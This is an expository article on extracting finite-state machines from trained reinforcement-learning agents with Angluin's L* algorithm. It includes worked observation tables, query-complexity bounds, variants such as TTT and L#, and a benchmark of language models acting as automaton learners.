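# Extracting a finite-state machine from a trained game-playing agent with Angluin's L* algorithm

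## What it means to describe a game-playing agent as a finite-state machine

A finite-state machine, or automaton, has a fixed number of internal states. It starts in one of them, receives input symbols one at a time, moves between states according to a fixed table, and produces outputs as it goes. Turnstiles, lift controllers and many network protocols work this way. A game-playing agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) is usually a neural network, whose learned parameters look nothing like a table of states. Its behaviour still has the same form, because it receives observations and produces actions that may depend on earlier observations. One can therefore ask whether some finite-state machine behaves exactly as the agent does, and try to find it. The classic procedure is the L* algorithm, published by Dana Angluin in 1987, which builds a machine using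 only answers to questions about the target's behaviour.

A toy agent makes the idea concrete. At each step it observes a key (k), a door (d) or nothing (n), and it answers with one of two actions, "walk" or "open". It opens a door only when it holds two keys, and opening spends both. It ignores any key beyond the second, and a door met with fewer than two keys changes nothing. The observation never includes the number of keys in hand, so the agent has to remember it. Three states are enough:

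| State (keys held) | on k | on d | on n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | walk, go to 1 | walk, stay in 0 | walk, stay in 0 |
| 1 | walk, go to 2 | walk, stay in 1 | walk, stay in 1 |
| 2 | walk, stay in 2 | open, go to 0 | walk, stay in 2 |

### Rules, policy and closed loop

The table describes the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed. People sometimes use "the automaton" to mean the rules of the game, or the combined system of agent and game. Each of the three has its own state machine, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

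*MetaOthello* (2026) defines the rules of a board game by a starting board, a validation rule that gives the legal moves on each board, and an update rule that gives the board resulting from each move. This is already close to a finite-state machine, with boards as states and moves as input symbols. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats games this way, using a machine that accepts a sequence of moves if every move in it is legal. Such a machine shows what can happen in the game and which orders of moves lead to the same position, though for most real board games it is far too large to write out. It doesn't describe how anyone plays. For example, if the rules of the toy game let a player open a door with a single key, the machine for the rules permits that move, even though the table above shows that this agent never makes it.

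The policy's machine takes observations as input and outputs actions. It covers every possible sequence of observations, including those the game never produces.

In the closed loop, the agent's actions feed the game and the game's observations feed the agent. Suppose the toy agent runs round a circular track, passing a key and then a door on each lap. The key reappears every lap, and nothing the agent does changes this order. A state of the loop consists of the agent's place on the track and the number of keys it holds. Two places and three possible key counts give six states, but the agent visits only four. It opens the door on every second lap and then starts over. It never meets a key while holding two, so an observer of this loop could not learn that it ignores a third key.

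The economics paper *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) has each player choose a finite-state machine to play a game in which each side either cooperates or defects in every round. The "grim" strategy, which cooperates until the other side defects and then defects forever, takes two states. When two grim machines play each other, neither defects first, so both cooperate in every round. Two one-state machines that always cooperate produce the same record of play, so the record can't be used to tell the two policies apart, even though only the grim machine would respond to a defection by defecting.

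Safety, however, often depends on the loop between agent and game. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) separate checks on a single decision from checks on whole trajectories. They point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still end in an unsafe state, because small errors add up over a long run. Trajectory checks need a model of the game as well as the agent, and they take much more computation.

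### DFA, Moore machine and Mealy machine

The three standard kinds of finite-state machine differ only in their outputs. In the notation of Fica and Otop (2025), in *Active Automata Learning with Advice*, a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of:

- a finite alphabet Σ of input symbols,
- a finite set of states Q with an initial state q₀,
- a transition function δ: Q × Σ → Q, which gives the next state,
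- a set F ⊆ Q of accepting states.

After reading a sequence, the DFA accepts if it is in a state from F and rejects otherwise. This binary result is its only output, and it can represent whether a sequence of moves is legal.

An agent has to output actions, so an output function λ replaces the set F. In a Moore machine, the output depends only on the state, λ: Q → Γ, where Γ is the set of actions. In a Mealy machine, it depends on the state and the current input, λ: Q × Σ → Γ. The table for the two-key agent describes a Mealy machine, because in state 2 the agent walks when the input is k and opens when the input is d.

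Either form can express the same behaviour, but the number of states may differ. A Moore version of the two-key agent, which gives its output after each change of state, needs a fourth state, "has just opened a door". In this state the agent holds no keys and reacts to later observations exactly as it does in state 0, but the state has to be separate because its output is "open". *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses Mealy-style machines for this reason.

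The difference is clearest for an agent with no memory, whose action depends only on what it sees now. Such an agent needs only one state in Mealy form, but in Moore form it needs one for each action it uses. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found this pattern in an agent that plays the Atari game Pong perfectly. In three of their four extraction settings, the smallest Moore machine had three states, one for each of the agent's three actions (the fourth setting gave four states). In the three-state machine that they drew, each observation led to the same state regardless of the machine's previous state, so the three states don't mean that the agent remembers three things.

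Koul and colleagues were working with a recurrent policy, meaning a network that carries a memory vector h, a list of real numbers, from one time step to the next. At each step the network condenses the observation into features f, updates its memory, and picks an action:

h′ = δ(f, h), action = π(h′)

Here h′ is the new memory vector. The action depends on the memory alone, so this would be a Moore machine if h ranged over a finite set instead of a continuous space. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so the set is in fact finite, but it is too large for this to help. The Atari networks of Koul and colleagues had 32 memory units, which at 32 bits each allows 2¹⁰²⁴ settings. A useful finite machine can exist only if the agent behaves the same way across vast numbers of these settings.

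### When two histories share a state

"Makes no difference" has an exact meaning, which goes back to a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s. Two histories u and v, each a finite sequence of observations, are equivalent if, for every continuation w, the agent produces the same actions while reading w whether w follows u or v. For a DFA, this means that uw and vw are either both accepted or both rejected for every w. A continuation that leads to different outputs is called a distinguishing suffix, and one is enough to prove that the two histories reach different states.

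In the toy example, the suffix d separates the history kk from the empty history and the history k, because the agent responds to d by opening after kk and by walking after the other two. No single observation separates the empty history from k, since the agent walks in every case. The suffix kd separates them, because the agent responds with walk, walk after the empty history and with walk, open after k. No continuation of any length separates kkk from kk, or kkd from the empty history, so each pair belongs to the same class. Every history falls into one of three classes, which are the three rows of the table.

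The number of classes is also the number of states in the minimal machine, the one with the fewest states among all machines with the same behaviour. If two histories lead a machine to the same state, it behaves the same way on every continuation, so the histories are equivalent. Any correct machine therefore needs at least one state per class. One state per class is also enough, because the classes themselves can serve as the states. If u and v are equivalent, then so are ua and va for any symbol a, so the class of a history and the next symbol together determine the next class. *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) builds the minimal DFA in this way. If there are infinitely many classes, no finite machine has that behaviour.

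Kalai and Stanford (1988) used the same count in game theory. *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games* defines the complexity of a strategy as the number of distinct strategies it turns into after different histories of play, which equals the number of states in the smallest automaton that plays it.

The main practical difficulty is that distinguishing suffixes can be long. Vafa and colleagues describe a simplified Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. The state is the number of disks in each column. They show two boards with the same legal next moves, where the shortest sequence that is legal on one and illegal on the other has length 4. About 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of length 29 are legal on both. Someone who tests with short or random continuations can therefore easily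 mistake two different states for the same one.

Whether two situations are equivalent also doesn't depend on whether they look alike to a person. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that single states of minimal machines for Pong and Bowling covered screens that a human would call quite different. They concluded that the minimal machine is a poor starting point for understanding an agent's decisions. They instead kept the larger machine, with hundreds or thousands of states, and collapsed only the long stretches where there is no choice to make. The minimal machine is still the right object for comparing behaviour, but its states have no names until a person adds labels such as "holds two keys".

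### What such a machine is good for

The most obvious use of such a machine is to inspect the agent. Koul and colleagues found that their Bowling agent ignored the screen. Its machine had only one observation symbol, and the agent went through an opening sequence of actions and then repeated a fixed loop. They note that this was not obvious from watching it play. Danesh and colleagues examined agents for seven Atari games. Most of their machines branched on observations at some points, but the agents kept their scores when the researchers deleted all but one branch at each of these points. The games were deterministic, so a fixed list of actions was enough. Even with a high score, such an agent has not learned to react to the game in any useful sense.

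Small machines can also reveal unintended behaviour. *Model Learning* (D'Souza, 2020) reproduces a case from a review by Frits Vaandrager, in which researchers used a Lego robot to press the keys of a card reader for internet banking. From the device's responses they learned a four-state Mealy machine that revealed a security flaw. The machine for the next version of the device had three states and no such flaw. The card reader was engineered hardware, which makes it an easier case than a neural network.

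Describing the policy as a finite-state machine also allows formal checking. Marzari and colleagues stress that tests alone cannot rule out rare failures. If the game also has a finite model, a program can examine the whole system that the policy and game form together. Hudák and colleagues do this for finite-state controllers, which are finite-state machines used as policies. Their controllers have some randomness in the actions and memory updates. The game state and controller state together form a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. A model checker (software that analyses every reachable state of a model) uses this chain to compute the controller's exact performance. For the neural network, they could only estimate performance from simulated games. In a drone problem with about 520,000 states, the network succeeded in roughly 61% of simulations, and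 controllers with three memory states extracted from it had a computed success rate of 58%.

The guarantee applies to the controller, though, and extends to the network only so far as the two behave alike. There is no general reason why a small machine should match a network exactly. If the toy agent stored every key it found and spent two per door, each number of keys would be a separate class. No finite machine could reproduce that agent, although one that counts to a hundred would be right in any game with fewer keys. Hudák and colleagues note that optimal play under partial information can require infinite memory. On one of their harder problems, the gap between network and controller widened as the network improved, and they traced it to the limit on the controller's memory.

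A claim that a machine "describes" an agent needs a measure of fidelity, meaning how closely the machine reproduces the agent's behaviour, and on which sequences. An average over typical play can miss important failures. In Breakout, Koul and colleagues' agent scored 773, while its finite versions scored between 377 and 423. The finite versions played the first board well, but after clearing it they never pressed the fire button, which the game required to continue.

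## How L* builds a machine from two kinds of query

The three-state table for the two-key agent came from a description of how the agent works. L* has to build the same table without that description, using only the input symbols (k, d and n) and a "teacher", which is anything that can answer two kinds of query. In a membership query, L* submits an input sequence and the teacher returns the target's output on it. In an equivalence query, L* submits a complete machine, the hypothesis, and the teacher either confirms that it matches the target on every sequence or returns a counterexample, a sequence on which the two differ. The guarantees of L* depend on every answer being correct, which is a strong assumption when the target is a neural network.

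### The observation table

*Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* (Fisman, 2018) explains the algorithm using an infinite table. The table has a row for every possible history and a column for every possible continuation, and each entry records the target's output after that history followed by that continuation. Equivalent histories have identical rows, so a target whose minimal machine has n states has n different rows, and at most n − 1 columns are enough to tell them apart. L* looks for those rows and columns without filling in the rest of the table.

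L* keeps a small piece of the infinite table and calls it the observation table. The set S contains prefixes, which are histories that stand for states, and the set E contains suffixes, which label the columns. The table has a row for every prefix in S and for every one-symbol extension of those prefixes, which L* uses to determine where each transition leads. L* fills in the entries with membership queries.

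In the original version, the target is a DFA, the entries are "accept" or "reject", and S and E both start with only the empty sequence ε. A Mealy machine produces output only when it reads an input symbol, so its table starts with one column per input symbol instead of the ε column. Van Heerdt's *Efficient Inference of Mealy Machines* adapts the algorithm and its proofs to this case.

The learner can turn the table into a hypothesis once the table meets two conditions:

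- It is closed if the row of every one-symbol extension equals the row of some prefix in S. An extension whose row matches nothing in S has reached a new state, so the learner moves it into S.
- It is consistent if, whenever two prefixes in S have equal rows, extending both by the same symbol gives equal rows again. If symbol a leads to rows that differ in column e, the learner adds the suffix ae as a new column, which separates the two prefixes.

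Each distinct row in S then becomes a state, and the row of ε is the start state. On symbol a, the machine moves from the state of prefix s to the state whose row equals the row of sa, and it outputs the entry in row s and column a. Every transition has a destination because the table is closed, and only one because the table is consistent.

### A run on the two-key agent

The learner starts with S = {ε} and asks twelve membership queries. Each entry is the agent's last action.

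| History | k | d | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε (in S) | walk | walk | walk |
| k | walk | walk | walk |
| d | walk | walk | walk |
| n | walk | walk | walk |

No sequence of two observations makes this agent open a door, so all four rows are equal. The table is therefore closed, and the first hypothesis has one state and always walks. The equivalence query fails. The teacher might return the counterexample kkd, on which the agent's last action is "open" and the hypothesis's is "walk".

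The learner now has to find out where in kkd the hypothesis goes wrong. It replaces longer and longer beginnings of the counterexample with the prefix in S that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. With only one state, that prefix is always ε:

- replacing nothing leaves kkd, and the agent opens,
- replacing k with ε leaves kd, and the agent walks,
- replacing kk with ε leaves d, and the agent walks.

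The answer changes at the first replacement. The continuation kd produces "open" after k and "walk" after ε, although the hypothesis puts both histories in the same state. So kd is a distinguishing suffix, and the learner adds it as a column.

| History | k | d | n | kd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε (in S) | walk | walk | walk | walk |
| k | walk | walk | walk | open |
| d | walk | walk | walk | walk |
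| n | walk | walk | walk | walk |

The row of k no longer matches anything in S. The learner moves k into S and adds rows for its three extensions.

| History | k | d | n | kd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε (in S) | walk | walk | walk | walk |
| k (in S) | walk | walk | walk | open |
| d | walk | walk | walk | walk |
| n | walk | walk | walk | walk |
| kk | walk | open | walk | open |
| kd | walk | walk | walk | open |
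| kn | walk | walk | walk | open |

The table still isn't closed, because the row of kk is new. Moving kk into S brings in three more extensions.

| History | k | d | n | kd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε (in S) | walk | walk | walk | walk |
| k (in S) | walk | walk | walk | open |
| kk (in S) | walk | open | walk | open |
| d | walk | walk | walk | walk |
| n | walk | walk | walk | walk |
| kd | walk | walk | walk | open |
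| kn | walk | walk | walk | open |
| kkk | walk | open | walk | open |
| kkd | walk | walk | walk | walk |
| kkn | walk | open | walk | open |

Every row now matches the row of a prefix in S, and the second hypothesis has three states. The row of kkk equals the row of kk, so the agent ignores a third key. The row of kkd equals the row of ε, so opening a door returns the agent to the start. If ε, k and kk stand for zero, one and two keys, the hypothesis is the same as the agent's own table, so the second equivalence query succeeds.

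The final table has 10 rows and 4 columns. Its 40 entries cover 37 different sequences, because kd, kkd and kkkd each occur twice. The agent acts after every observation, so one run on a sequence also gives the answers to the queries for all its prefixes. This means 21 runs are enough to fill the table.

Angluin's original algorithm instead adds the counterexample kkd and all its prefixes to S and leaves the columns unchanged. S then contains both ε and k, whose rows contain only "walk". Extending each by k gives the histories k and kk, whose rows differ in column d. The table is therefore inconsistent, so the algorithm adds a column labelled with k followed by d. This is the same suffix kd, but the finished table has 13 rows because kkd stays in S even though it represents the same state as ε. In D'Souza's worked example, where the target accepts sequences with an even number of a's and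 an even number of b's, the original method ends with six prefixes in S for a machine with four states.

Adding a single suffix avoids such duplicates. A history enters S only if its row is new, so no two histories in S have equal rows and the table is always consistent.

### Why it ends with the minimal machine

The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* give short arguments for the two facts the proof needs. One is that S never has more than n different rows, because histories with different rows reach different states of the target, which has only n states.

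The other is that every counterexample leads to at least one new row in S. Take a counterexample w₁…wₘ and cut it off at the first output on which hypothesis and target disagree. Let sᵢ be the prefix in S for the state that the hypothesis reaches after i symbols, and consider the target's last output on

sᵢ wᵢ₊₁ … wₘ

For i = 0 this is the target's output on the counterexample itself, and for i = m − 1 it is the table entry from which the hypothesis took its output. These two outputs differ, so for some i from 1 to m − 1, the answers for sᵢ₋₁wᵢwᵢ₊₁…wₘ and sᵢwᵢ₊₁…wₘ differ. The hypothesis moves from the state of sᵢ₋₁ to the state of sᵢ on wᵢ because the histories sᵢ₋₁wᵢ and sᵢ have equal rows, but the suffix wᵢ₊₁…wₘ separates them. Once the learner adds that suffix as a column, the row of sᵢ₋₁wᵢ differs from the row of sᵢ in the new column and from every other row in S in the old columns,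 so it belongs to a new state.

So there can be at most n − 1 counterexamples, and the learner makes at most n equivalence queries. It stops only when the teacher confirms a hypothesis. That hypothesis is correct and has at most n states. Since every correct machine has at least n states, it is the minimal machine. The learner doesn't need n as an input, but it can't determine that it has finished without the teacher's confirmation. The first table above was closed and consistent, but its hypothesis was wrong.

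### How many queries it takes

Here |Σ| is the number of input symbols and m is the length of the longest counterexample. If the learner adds one suffix per counterexample, the table for a DFA has at most |Σ|n + 1 rows and n columns, or roughly |Σ|n² entries. (For a Mealy machine, the starting columns raise the maximum number of columns to n + |Σ| − 1.) The learner must also find the useful suffix in each counterexample, which can take up to m queries if it tries every position from the left, as in the version that Fisman presents.

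Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire replaced this scan with a binary search. The answers at the two ends are known to differ. The learner asks about the middle position. If the answer there equals the one at the left end, a change must lie in the right half, and otherwise one lies in the left half. Repeating this takes about log₂ m queries, so a counterexample of 1,000 symbols costs about 10 queries instead of up to 1,000. The total number of membership queries is then

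O(|Σ|n² + n log m)

The original L* can add m prefixes to S for each counterexample, which raises its bound to O(|Σ|n²m). According to Kruger's *How to handle long counterexamples*, the best algorithms of the last thirty years all have a worst case of |Σ|n² + n log m. With the binary search, intermediate hypotheses are no longer guaranteed to be minimal, as van Heerdt notes, but the final machine is still minimal.

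For an agent, |Σ| is usually the main concern. A machine with 100 states and 1,000 distinct observations gives |Σ|n² = 10 million, and the term with m is small by comparison. Fica and Otop argue that better algorithms can give only limited help, because singling out one of exponentially many machines takes a minimum amount of information. They propose giving the learner some of that information beforehand, as rules that one sequence can replace another without changing the result. For the two-key agent, one such rule could be that observing nothing never affects later behaviour. The learner could then fill in three of the ten rows (n, kn and kkn) without making queries. A false rule, however, can prevent the learner from ever finding the right machine.

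### What TTT saves

The bound covers the number of queries but not their length. Counterexamples recorded from a running system can be very long, and most of their symbols may have nothing to do with the error. *The TTT Algorithm* (Isberner, Howar and Steffen, 2014) illustrates this with a file that a program can open, read and close, but can write to only if an earlier command made it writable while it was closed. The counterexample has fifteen operations, but only three matter: make writable, open, write. Rivest and Schapire's method stores the eight operations after "make writable" as a suffix. The learner then repeats the unnecessary opening, reading and closing for every row of the table.

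TTT replaces the table with a discrimination tree, an idea from Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani. Each inner node of the tree holds a suffix and each leaf holds a state. To find the state for a history, the learner asks for the output on the history followed by the suffix at the root, takes the branch for that output, and continues until it reaches a leaf. A tree for the two-key agent needs only d at the root and kd below it. If the agent opens on d, it holds two keys. If not, kd separates one key from none. One or two queries therefore place a history, where the table takes four, because the columns k and n never separate anything. (The learner also has to ask for the output of each transition, which the table gets from those columns.)

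The algorithm then replaces a suffix taken from a counterexample with one made by putting a single symbol in front of a suffix already in the tree. In the paper's running example, the target accepts sequences in which the number of a's is 3, 7, 11 and so on, and ignores b's. The counterexample bbbaaabbb first yields the suffix aabbb. After the replacement, the suffixes are ε, a and aa, as if the teacher had supplied the shortest possible counterexample. TTT's memory use grows in proportion to |Σ|n, the same order as the machine itself.

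Isberner and colleagues tested TTT on models of three software systems, with 50, 97 and 664 states, using random traces of up to 3,000 symbols as counterexamples. The original L* and similar algorithms ran out of memory on long traces. TTT needed 25–50% as many membership queries as a version without the clean-up, and on the largest system about one sixtieth as many input symbols. On the 50-state system, however, Kearns and Vazirani's older method used fewer symbols than TTT once counterexamples reached a length of 800, because that system has few loops and its traces contain little redundancy. TTT's worst-case number of queries is no better than that of Rivest and Schapire's method.

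The speed at which the target answers queries is still a typical bottleneck, according to *LearnLib 10 Years Later (2025)*, a paper on a widely used software library for automata learning. The library has two newer learners that, like TTT, store only the prefixes and suffixes they need.

### Why neither kind of query is enough

A learner that uses only membership queries may need exponentially many of them to identify a small machine. For example, a DFA can work like a combination lock, accepting exactly one sequence of ℓ binary symbols. It has ℓ + 2 states, one for each number of correct symbols so far (from 0 to ℓ) and one for failure. Each wrong combination the learner tries rules out only that combination. Angluin (1988) shows in *Queries and Concept Learning* that any method limited to membership queries needs 2^ℓ − 1 of them in the worst case. For ℓ = 20, the machine has 22 states and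 the learner may need 1,048,575 queries. An agent that behaves normally except after one particular sequence of observations poses the same problem.

The bound still holds if the learner can also make equivalence queries, as long as the teacher answers only yes or no. If the teacher must also return a counterexample, the learner can get the combination by proposing a machine that rejects everything, because the combination is the only sequence the teacher can return.

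A learner with only equivalence queries would eventually succeed by proposing every possible machine in order of size, but there are far too many to try. There are about 5 × 10¹³ DFAs with ten states and two symbols, according to the formula Fisman gives. Angluin later proved that no way of choosing hypotheses reduces the work to a polynomial amount if the teacher is free to pick unhelpful counterexamples. A polynomial-time algorithm does exist if the teacher always returns the first counterexample in dictionary order. With membership queries, the learner doesn't need the teacher to choose helpfully, because it can use any counterexample to find the step at which its hypothesis failed.

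For some targets, a learner does not need equivalence queries. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* deals with machines in which a random walk soon visits every state. The learner takes one long random walk and then uses further walks based on it. If the first walk visits every state, the procedure produces a machine equivalent to the target in polynomial time. In a combination lock, by contrast, a random walk almost always makes a mistake early and never gets near the accepting state.

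### Learning without a reset

Every membership query starts from the target's initial state, so the learner must be able to reset the target between queries. This takes almost no time for a network that can be run from its starting memory, but for other systems it can be the slowest part of learning. Halm gives the example of a remote web application that answers a request in milliseconds but takes minutes to restart, if it can be restarted at all.

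Rivest and Schapire dealt with this case in *Inference of finite automata using homing sequences (1989)*. A homing sequence is a fixed input sequence whose outputs reveal which state the machine is in at the end, wherever it started. For the two-key agent, kd is one:

| Keys at the start | Actions on kd | Keys at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | walk, walk | 1 |
| 1 | walk, open | 0 |
| 2 | walk, open | 0 |

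If the agent opens the door, it now holds no keys, and if it walks past, it holds one. The outputs don't show whether the agent began with one key or two, but the learner only needs to know the agent's current state, so it can use the homing sequence in place of a reset. The learner keeps a separate copy of L* for each possible output of the sequence, and after each use it continues with the copy for the output it saw.

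The learner starts with a guessed homing sequence because it doesn't have the machine's table, which it would need to compute one. If the same output of the guessed sequence is later followed by different answers to the same query, that output must correspond to more than one state, and the learner lengthens the sequence to separate them. Running several copies of L* takes extra queries. Halm reports that a more recent method, hW-inference, needs no reset and significantly outperforms Rivest and Schapire's method.

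No method of this kind can recover states that the target has left for good. For example, once a learner has provoked the "grim" player of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it can no longer test how that player behaves while still cooperating.

### Language models as learners

Menaged, Lior and colleagues (June 2026) used language models as the learner in *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* The targets were 80 randomly generated minimal DFAs over two symbols, 20 each with 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and 8–9 states. At every step the model had to make either a membership query or an equivalence query. A failed equivalence query returned a randomly chosen counterexample at most three symbols longer than the shortest. The model could use at most twice as many queries as L* or TTT, whichever had needed fewer on the same target.

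All six models solved some of the smallest targets, but success rates fell quickly as the targets grew. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 85% of targets with 4–5 states, and Gemini 3 Flash, which reasoned at only some of the steps, solved 15%. The three models that ran without step-by-step reasoning (GPT-5.4 in that setting, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Llama 3.3 70B) solved no targets with four or more states. On targets with 8–9 states, no model solved more than 25%, while L* and TTT solved all of them.

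Even when Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on the 8–9-state targets, it used about 45.8% more queries than TTT. On small targets, a language model could need fewer queries. For a DFA that accepts every sequence containing at least one b, Gemini proposed "reject everything", then "accept everything", then the right answer, while L* took six queries and TTT nine. This comparison counts both kinds of query equally, which favours a learner that guesses whole machines. In 92.5% of the tasks, Gemini made more equivalence queries than the target had states, which L* and TTT never do. Making so many equivalence queries would be a drawback with a neural network, because no one can answer them directly.

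To find out why runs failed, Menaged and colleagues gave the answers each model had collected to three standard algorithms that learn from fixed data. If any of the algorithms could work out the DFA, the model had enough information and had failed to use it. Otherwise, it had made the wrong queries. Every model failed in both ways, and the weaker ones mostly failed to collect enough information. The models also wasted queries as the record grew. After about 60 steps, around 20% of the queries from even the least wasteful model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, repeated earlier ones or proposed machines that earlier answers had already ruled out.

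The set-up made the task harder than necessary in some ways. The models saw their earlier queries and the answers, but not their earlier reasoning, and they couldn't run code. A model that could write and run a program could run L* itself. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved none of the targets when it had only as many queries as the better classic algorithm, but 55% when it had twice as many. The test left out GPT-5.4 with reasoning because of its cost, and developers have released stronger models since June 2026, so the success rates describe the six models tested, not the best models now available.

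## Putting membership queries to a trained agent

A short program can answer membership queries about a trained network. Suppose a neural network has learned to behave like the two-key agent. To find out what it does after kkd, the program sets the network's memory vector to its starting value, feeds in two images of a key and one of a door, and records the action after each. It doesn't need to run the game. It can also save the memory vector after kk and continue from there, instead of replaying both keys for every column of the table.

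The experimenter has to decide which images count as the input symbol k, how to turn the network's raw output into an entry in L*'s observation table, and how to handle sequences that could never occur in play. These choices can change the machine that L* finds, even though the network stays the same.

### Turning images into symbols

L* needs a finite alphabet, which an agent that sees camera images or sensor readings doesn't provide. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020) points out that real-valued signals give infinitely many symbols, so the learner performs badly or never finishes. The usual remedy is a mapper, software that sits between the learner and the target. Ali, Sun and Zhao (2019), in *Model Learning: A Survey on Foundation, Tools and Applications*, describe one that researchers used to study the servers of a botnet. It turned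 each abstract symbol into a valid network message and translated the servers' replies back into symbols. For a game-playing agent, the mapper would turn the symbol k into an image of a key.

An alphabet can be too coarse. Suppose the game has red and blue keys, and the agent counts only the red ones. If k stands for both, the query kkd leads to "open" when the mapper picks two red keys and to "walk" when it picks a blue one. Although the agent is deterministic, the learner gets two answers to the same query, and no deterministic machine fits both. Ali and colleagues describe methods that use such conflicts to refine the alphabet automatically. Here, such a method would split k into two symbols.

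The conflict never appears if the mapper always uses the same picture of a red key. The table is then consistent, but the finished machine is wrong about blue keys. Repeating some queries with different images for each symbol is a sensible precaution.

An alphabet that is too fine requires more queries than necessary, because the number of queries grows with |Σ|n². If the mapper split each of the toy agent's three observations into a hundred variants, the learner would need about a hundred times as many queries to find the same three states.

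If the game's program exposes its own variables, a person can define symbols such as "key" and "door" directly, which makes the machine easy to read. The symbols can also be derived from the network, either by clustering its internal features or by training a small extra network to compress observations into discrete codes, as Koul and colleagues did. These symbols are more likely to reflect distinctions the agent uses, but a person has to work out what each one means.

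### Choosing what to record

A policy network usually computes a probability for each action. The simplest way to answer a query is to record only the most probable action. This gives an ordinary Mealy machine, and the answers are repeatable even if the agent picks its actions at random during play. However, it doesn't distinguish a state in which the agent opens a door with probability 0.51 from one in which it does so with probability 0.99.

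Recording all the probabilities keeps this information but can produce far too many states. If the network opens the first door with probability 0.97 and the second with 0.95, an exact comparison puts the two situations in different states. Small drifts like this may continue for as long as the agent plays, so there may be no finite machine to find. Allowing a tolerance helps, but the rows no longer fall into distinct groups. With a tolerance of 0.05, for example, 0.90 matches 0.94 and 0.94 matches 0.98, but 0.90 doesn't match 0.98. Rounding to fixed steps restores the groups but separates nearly equal values that lie on either side of a boundary.

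The entry can also be the answer to a yes/no question about the play so far, which makes the result a DFA. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) applies L* to recurrent networks this way. For the toy agent, the answer to "has it ever tried to open something when no door was there?" is always no, so one state is enough. The question "has it opened a door yet?" needs four states, one for each number of keys before the first opening and one for everything afterwards. Extracting a machine for a well-chosen question can therefore take much less work than extracting the whole policy, but the machine doesn't describe anything else the agent does.

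### Histories that can't happen

The network also responds to sequences that the game can't generate. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) gives the example of a program that monitors traffic for danger, where there is no need to learn how the program responds to teleporting cars.

L* queries such histories from the start. On the circular track described earlier, keys and doors alternate, so kk never occurs, but the first table already contains it. If the network trained only on this track, nothing in training shaped its reaction to kk, and the learner may use many states to represent behaviour that is merely a by-product.

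Even if the network follows the two-key rule everywhere, the size of the machine depends on what the teacher returns for impossible histories:

| Answer on an impossible history | States in the smallest machine |
|---|---|
| the network's own action | 3 |
| a special output, "impossible" | 5 |
| "don't care" | 2 |

The three-state machine is the familiar key counter. The five-state machine has one state for each of the four situations that occur on the track, plus one for when something impossible has happened. It describes the policy and the game together because it must also represent what can come next.

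If impossible histories are marked "don't care", the learned machine may do anything on them. One machine that fits has two states and switches between them at every door, so it walks past the first door, opens the second, and so on. Another switches at every key instead. The two behave identically on the track, but on kkd the first walks and the second opens. The smallest machine is therefore no longer unique, and neither of these counts keys the way the agent does. Either is good enough to predict play on this track, but predicting what the agent will do on a new level, where two keys might appear in a row, requires querying the bare network.

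### Learning with "don't care" entries

"Don't care" entries break the way L* compares rows. The row (walk, don't care) is compatible with both (walk, walk) and (walk, open), which are not compatible with each other, so the learner can't tell which state the first row belongs to. It has to fill in the gaps consistently while using as few states as possible. As Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager (2026) explain in *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata*, even deciding whether any DFA with a given number of states fits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases.

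Their algorithm builds on L#, a recent relative of L* that stores the answers in a tree instead of a table. It passes the tree to a constraint solver, which looks for a machine with n states that agrees with every definite answer. If there isn't one, the algorithm raises n by one. Otherwise, the teacher checks the machine and returns a counterexample only if the machine gets a definite answer wrong. An earlier algorithm based on L* solved only about half of a standard set of test problems, while the new one solved almost all of them within 200 seconds each. So NP-hardness doesn't rule out the approach in practice, at least for small machines.

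*Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (2024) adapts L* to strategies for games in which the player sees only part of the state. It uses two special symbols: "don't care" for observation sequences that can't occur, and "don't know" for sequences that can occur but for which the strategy specifies no action. The second symbol is unnecessary for a neural network, which always produces some action, but a strategy stored as a table can have gaps.

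If the learner knows in advance which sequences are impossible, it can skip querying them. *Greybox Learning of Languages Recognizable by Event-Recording Automata* (2024) does this for systems with clocks, where some sequences have contradictory timing constraints.

Kruger and colleagues also use advance knowledge, but they treat "impossible" as a definite output, as in the five-state machine above. This avoids the gap-filling problem. It also lets the learner stop a query early, because every extension of an impossible sequence is also impossible. They give the learner a reference, a DFA that accepts the sequences that can occur. On a 115-state model of a component from a chip-making machine, a learner with an exact reference needed 8,368 input symbols on average. Plain L# had found only 27 states when it reached the limit of a million symbols.

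The researchers admit that such an exact reference is unrealistic for industrial components. For runtime monitors, however, they could derive one from a model of the environment, and a game with known rules is a similar case. Mistakes in the reference can mislead the learner. In tests on implementations of the security protocol TLS, the researchers redirected four transitions of a correct reference, and the learner that trusted the reference completely then learned the wrong machine in every run.

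### Querying through the game

Without a list of possible sequences, one can leave the agent inside the game and use only observations that the game produces, so impossible histories never come up. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) has a small example of this effect, in which a machine can perform an action b from its initial state but never does so once it is connected to a second machine that cannot perform b at that point.

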